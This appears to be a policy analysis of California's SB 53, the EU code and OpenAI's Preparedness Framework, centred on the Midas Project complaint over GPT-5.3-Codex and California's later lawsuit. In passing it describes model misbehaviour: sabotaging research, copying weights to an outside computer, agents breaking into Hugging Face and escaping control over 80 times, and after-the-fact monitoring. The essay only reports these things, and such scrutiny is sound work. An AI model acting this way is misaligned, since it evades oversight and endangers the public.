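The European code deals with uncertainty more directly than SB 53. Signatories must allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities, for later improvements, and for attackers who get round the safeguards. The code does not fix the size of the margin, so a developer can choose a small one. But a signatory that ignored the uncertainty entirely would break the code, even if its own framework allowed this. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whereas SB 53 relies on fines.

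A law that enforces a company's framework also gives the company a reason to write a weaker one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic explains that its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions to other documents. The definitions do differ a good deal. An attack that killed 100 people would count under SB 53 but fall well short of the severe harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. But if Gallagher is right, SB 53 does not enforce the promises that people associate with ASL-3.

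Gallagher argues that someone other than the companies should set minimum standards. She compares the problem to financial auditing in the United States, where an expert non-profit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also discusses the policy writer Dean Ball's opposing view that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. The accounting model partly addresses Ball's objection, since experts would write the rules. But it would not improve the tests, so an auditor using a saturated biology test would be as uncertain as the developer.

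### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for a model treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case might become the first test of the law.

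The dispute concerns one line of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the company must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal use. These safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as sabotaging research or copying its weights to an outside computer.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed the models' actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use, but argued that it did not need one. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions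 without human direction.

| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High in cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | Models that bypass OpenAI's controls are dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any area | Unclear, since it may apply only to autonomous models |
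| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one of the claims that can show the risk is low enough | Midas Project |

The description of the risk makes OpenAI's reading possible, but the appendix counts heavily against it. The appendix lets the company cite a model's lack of autonomy when arguing that its safeguards are sufficient. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, the company could never use that argument. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to show formally that its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were sufficient, and could have cited the model's limited autonomy as part of that case.

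Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two other commentators, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the evidence for this was thin. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't prove long-range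 autonomy, since studying software for hours is easier than running a whole attack that may involve deceiving people.

OpenAI also required more evidence for misalignment safeguards than for cyber safeguards. It added cyber safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but it left out misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Yet a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. A model that could do this would come close to meeting the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. If uncertainty about the model's cyber ability justified precautions, uncertainty about its autonomy probably did too.

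The complaint has had no known legal result. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any finding since. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. The law's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the disputed line required.

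Critics raised a similar question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a model already in use inside OpenAI appeared to meet the definition of Critical. If it did, OpenAI should have stopped development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

### Whether "treated as High" means "is High"

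The duties in OpenAI's framework apply to models that "reach" High, and the Safety Advisory Group's options do not include treating a model as High while it is still unclear whether it has reached that level. If the framework is read literally, a precautionary classification might therefore be voluntary, and the company could choose which safeguards to apply.

OpenAI's defence of its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex concerned autonomy, not the difference between reaching High and being treated as High. The model's system card announced that the company was "activating the associated safeguards", so in practice OpenAI seems to have accepted that the duties were the same. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly required the company to act as though an uncleared model had crossed the threshold. Google's framework sets out what happens when an assessment indicates that a model has reached a level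 and when it indicates that the model has not. Its rules for accepting risk do not mention inconclusive assessments, although Google has applied safeguards to models it could not clear.

No court appears to have decided whether a precautionary classification triggers the full duties. It arguably should, at least once a company has told the public that it is applying the higher tier's safeguards, because customers and governments rely on that statement. The company could also be liable under SB 53 for misleading them if it quietly left out some of those safeguards. OpenAI's disclosure in the system card helps the company because a careful reader could see what it had not done.

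When a company treats a model as High, it puts a warning on record without admitting that the model is dangerous. After publishing that warning, the company would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect harm.

A company that classifies a model cautiously therefore takes on the safeguards and also invites scrutiny of each one, which a less careful company may avoid. If OpenAI had declared GPT-5.3-Codex to be below High, the disputed line would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had to challenge the company's reading of its test results, which is much harder to do from outside.

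The maximum fine probably matters less than delays. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion when Gallagher wrote, so a $1 million penalty would have been about one part in 730,000 of its value. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI said stronger security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that expects a precautionary classification to bring both delays and legal complaints has a reason to interpret unclear results more favourably.

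OpenAI's later conduct has made it less clear which of its documents creates the legal duties. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report based on Fortune's coverage, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law, that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the rules. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for loss of control, so its ratings could not simply replace the missing ones.

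California eventually sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported two claims, one under the state's general law against unfair business practices and one for public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and development and lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quoted the attorney general as saying that OpenAI had chosen to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major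 AI lab had identified.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, although the court might count misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices. Such an order could constrain OpenAI's testing far more than a fine under SB 53. It would also show that a company can face legal consequences for its public promises about safety even when they appear only in a voluntary document. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

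Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for caution without excusing developers from their promises. A law could require full safeguards for any model that a developer treats as over a threshold, but bar anyone from using that classification as proof that the model was dangerous. It could also require a developer that clears a model to publish its reasons in as much detail as it would for a model over the threshold. Developers would then face similar scrutiny either way, and would gain less by calling a model safe when they were unsure.
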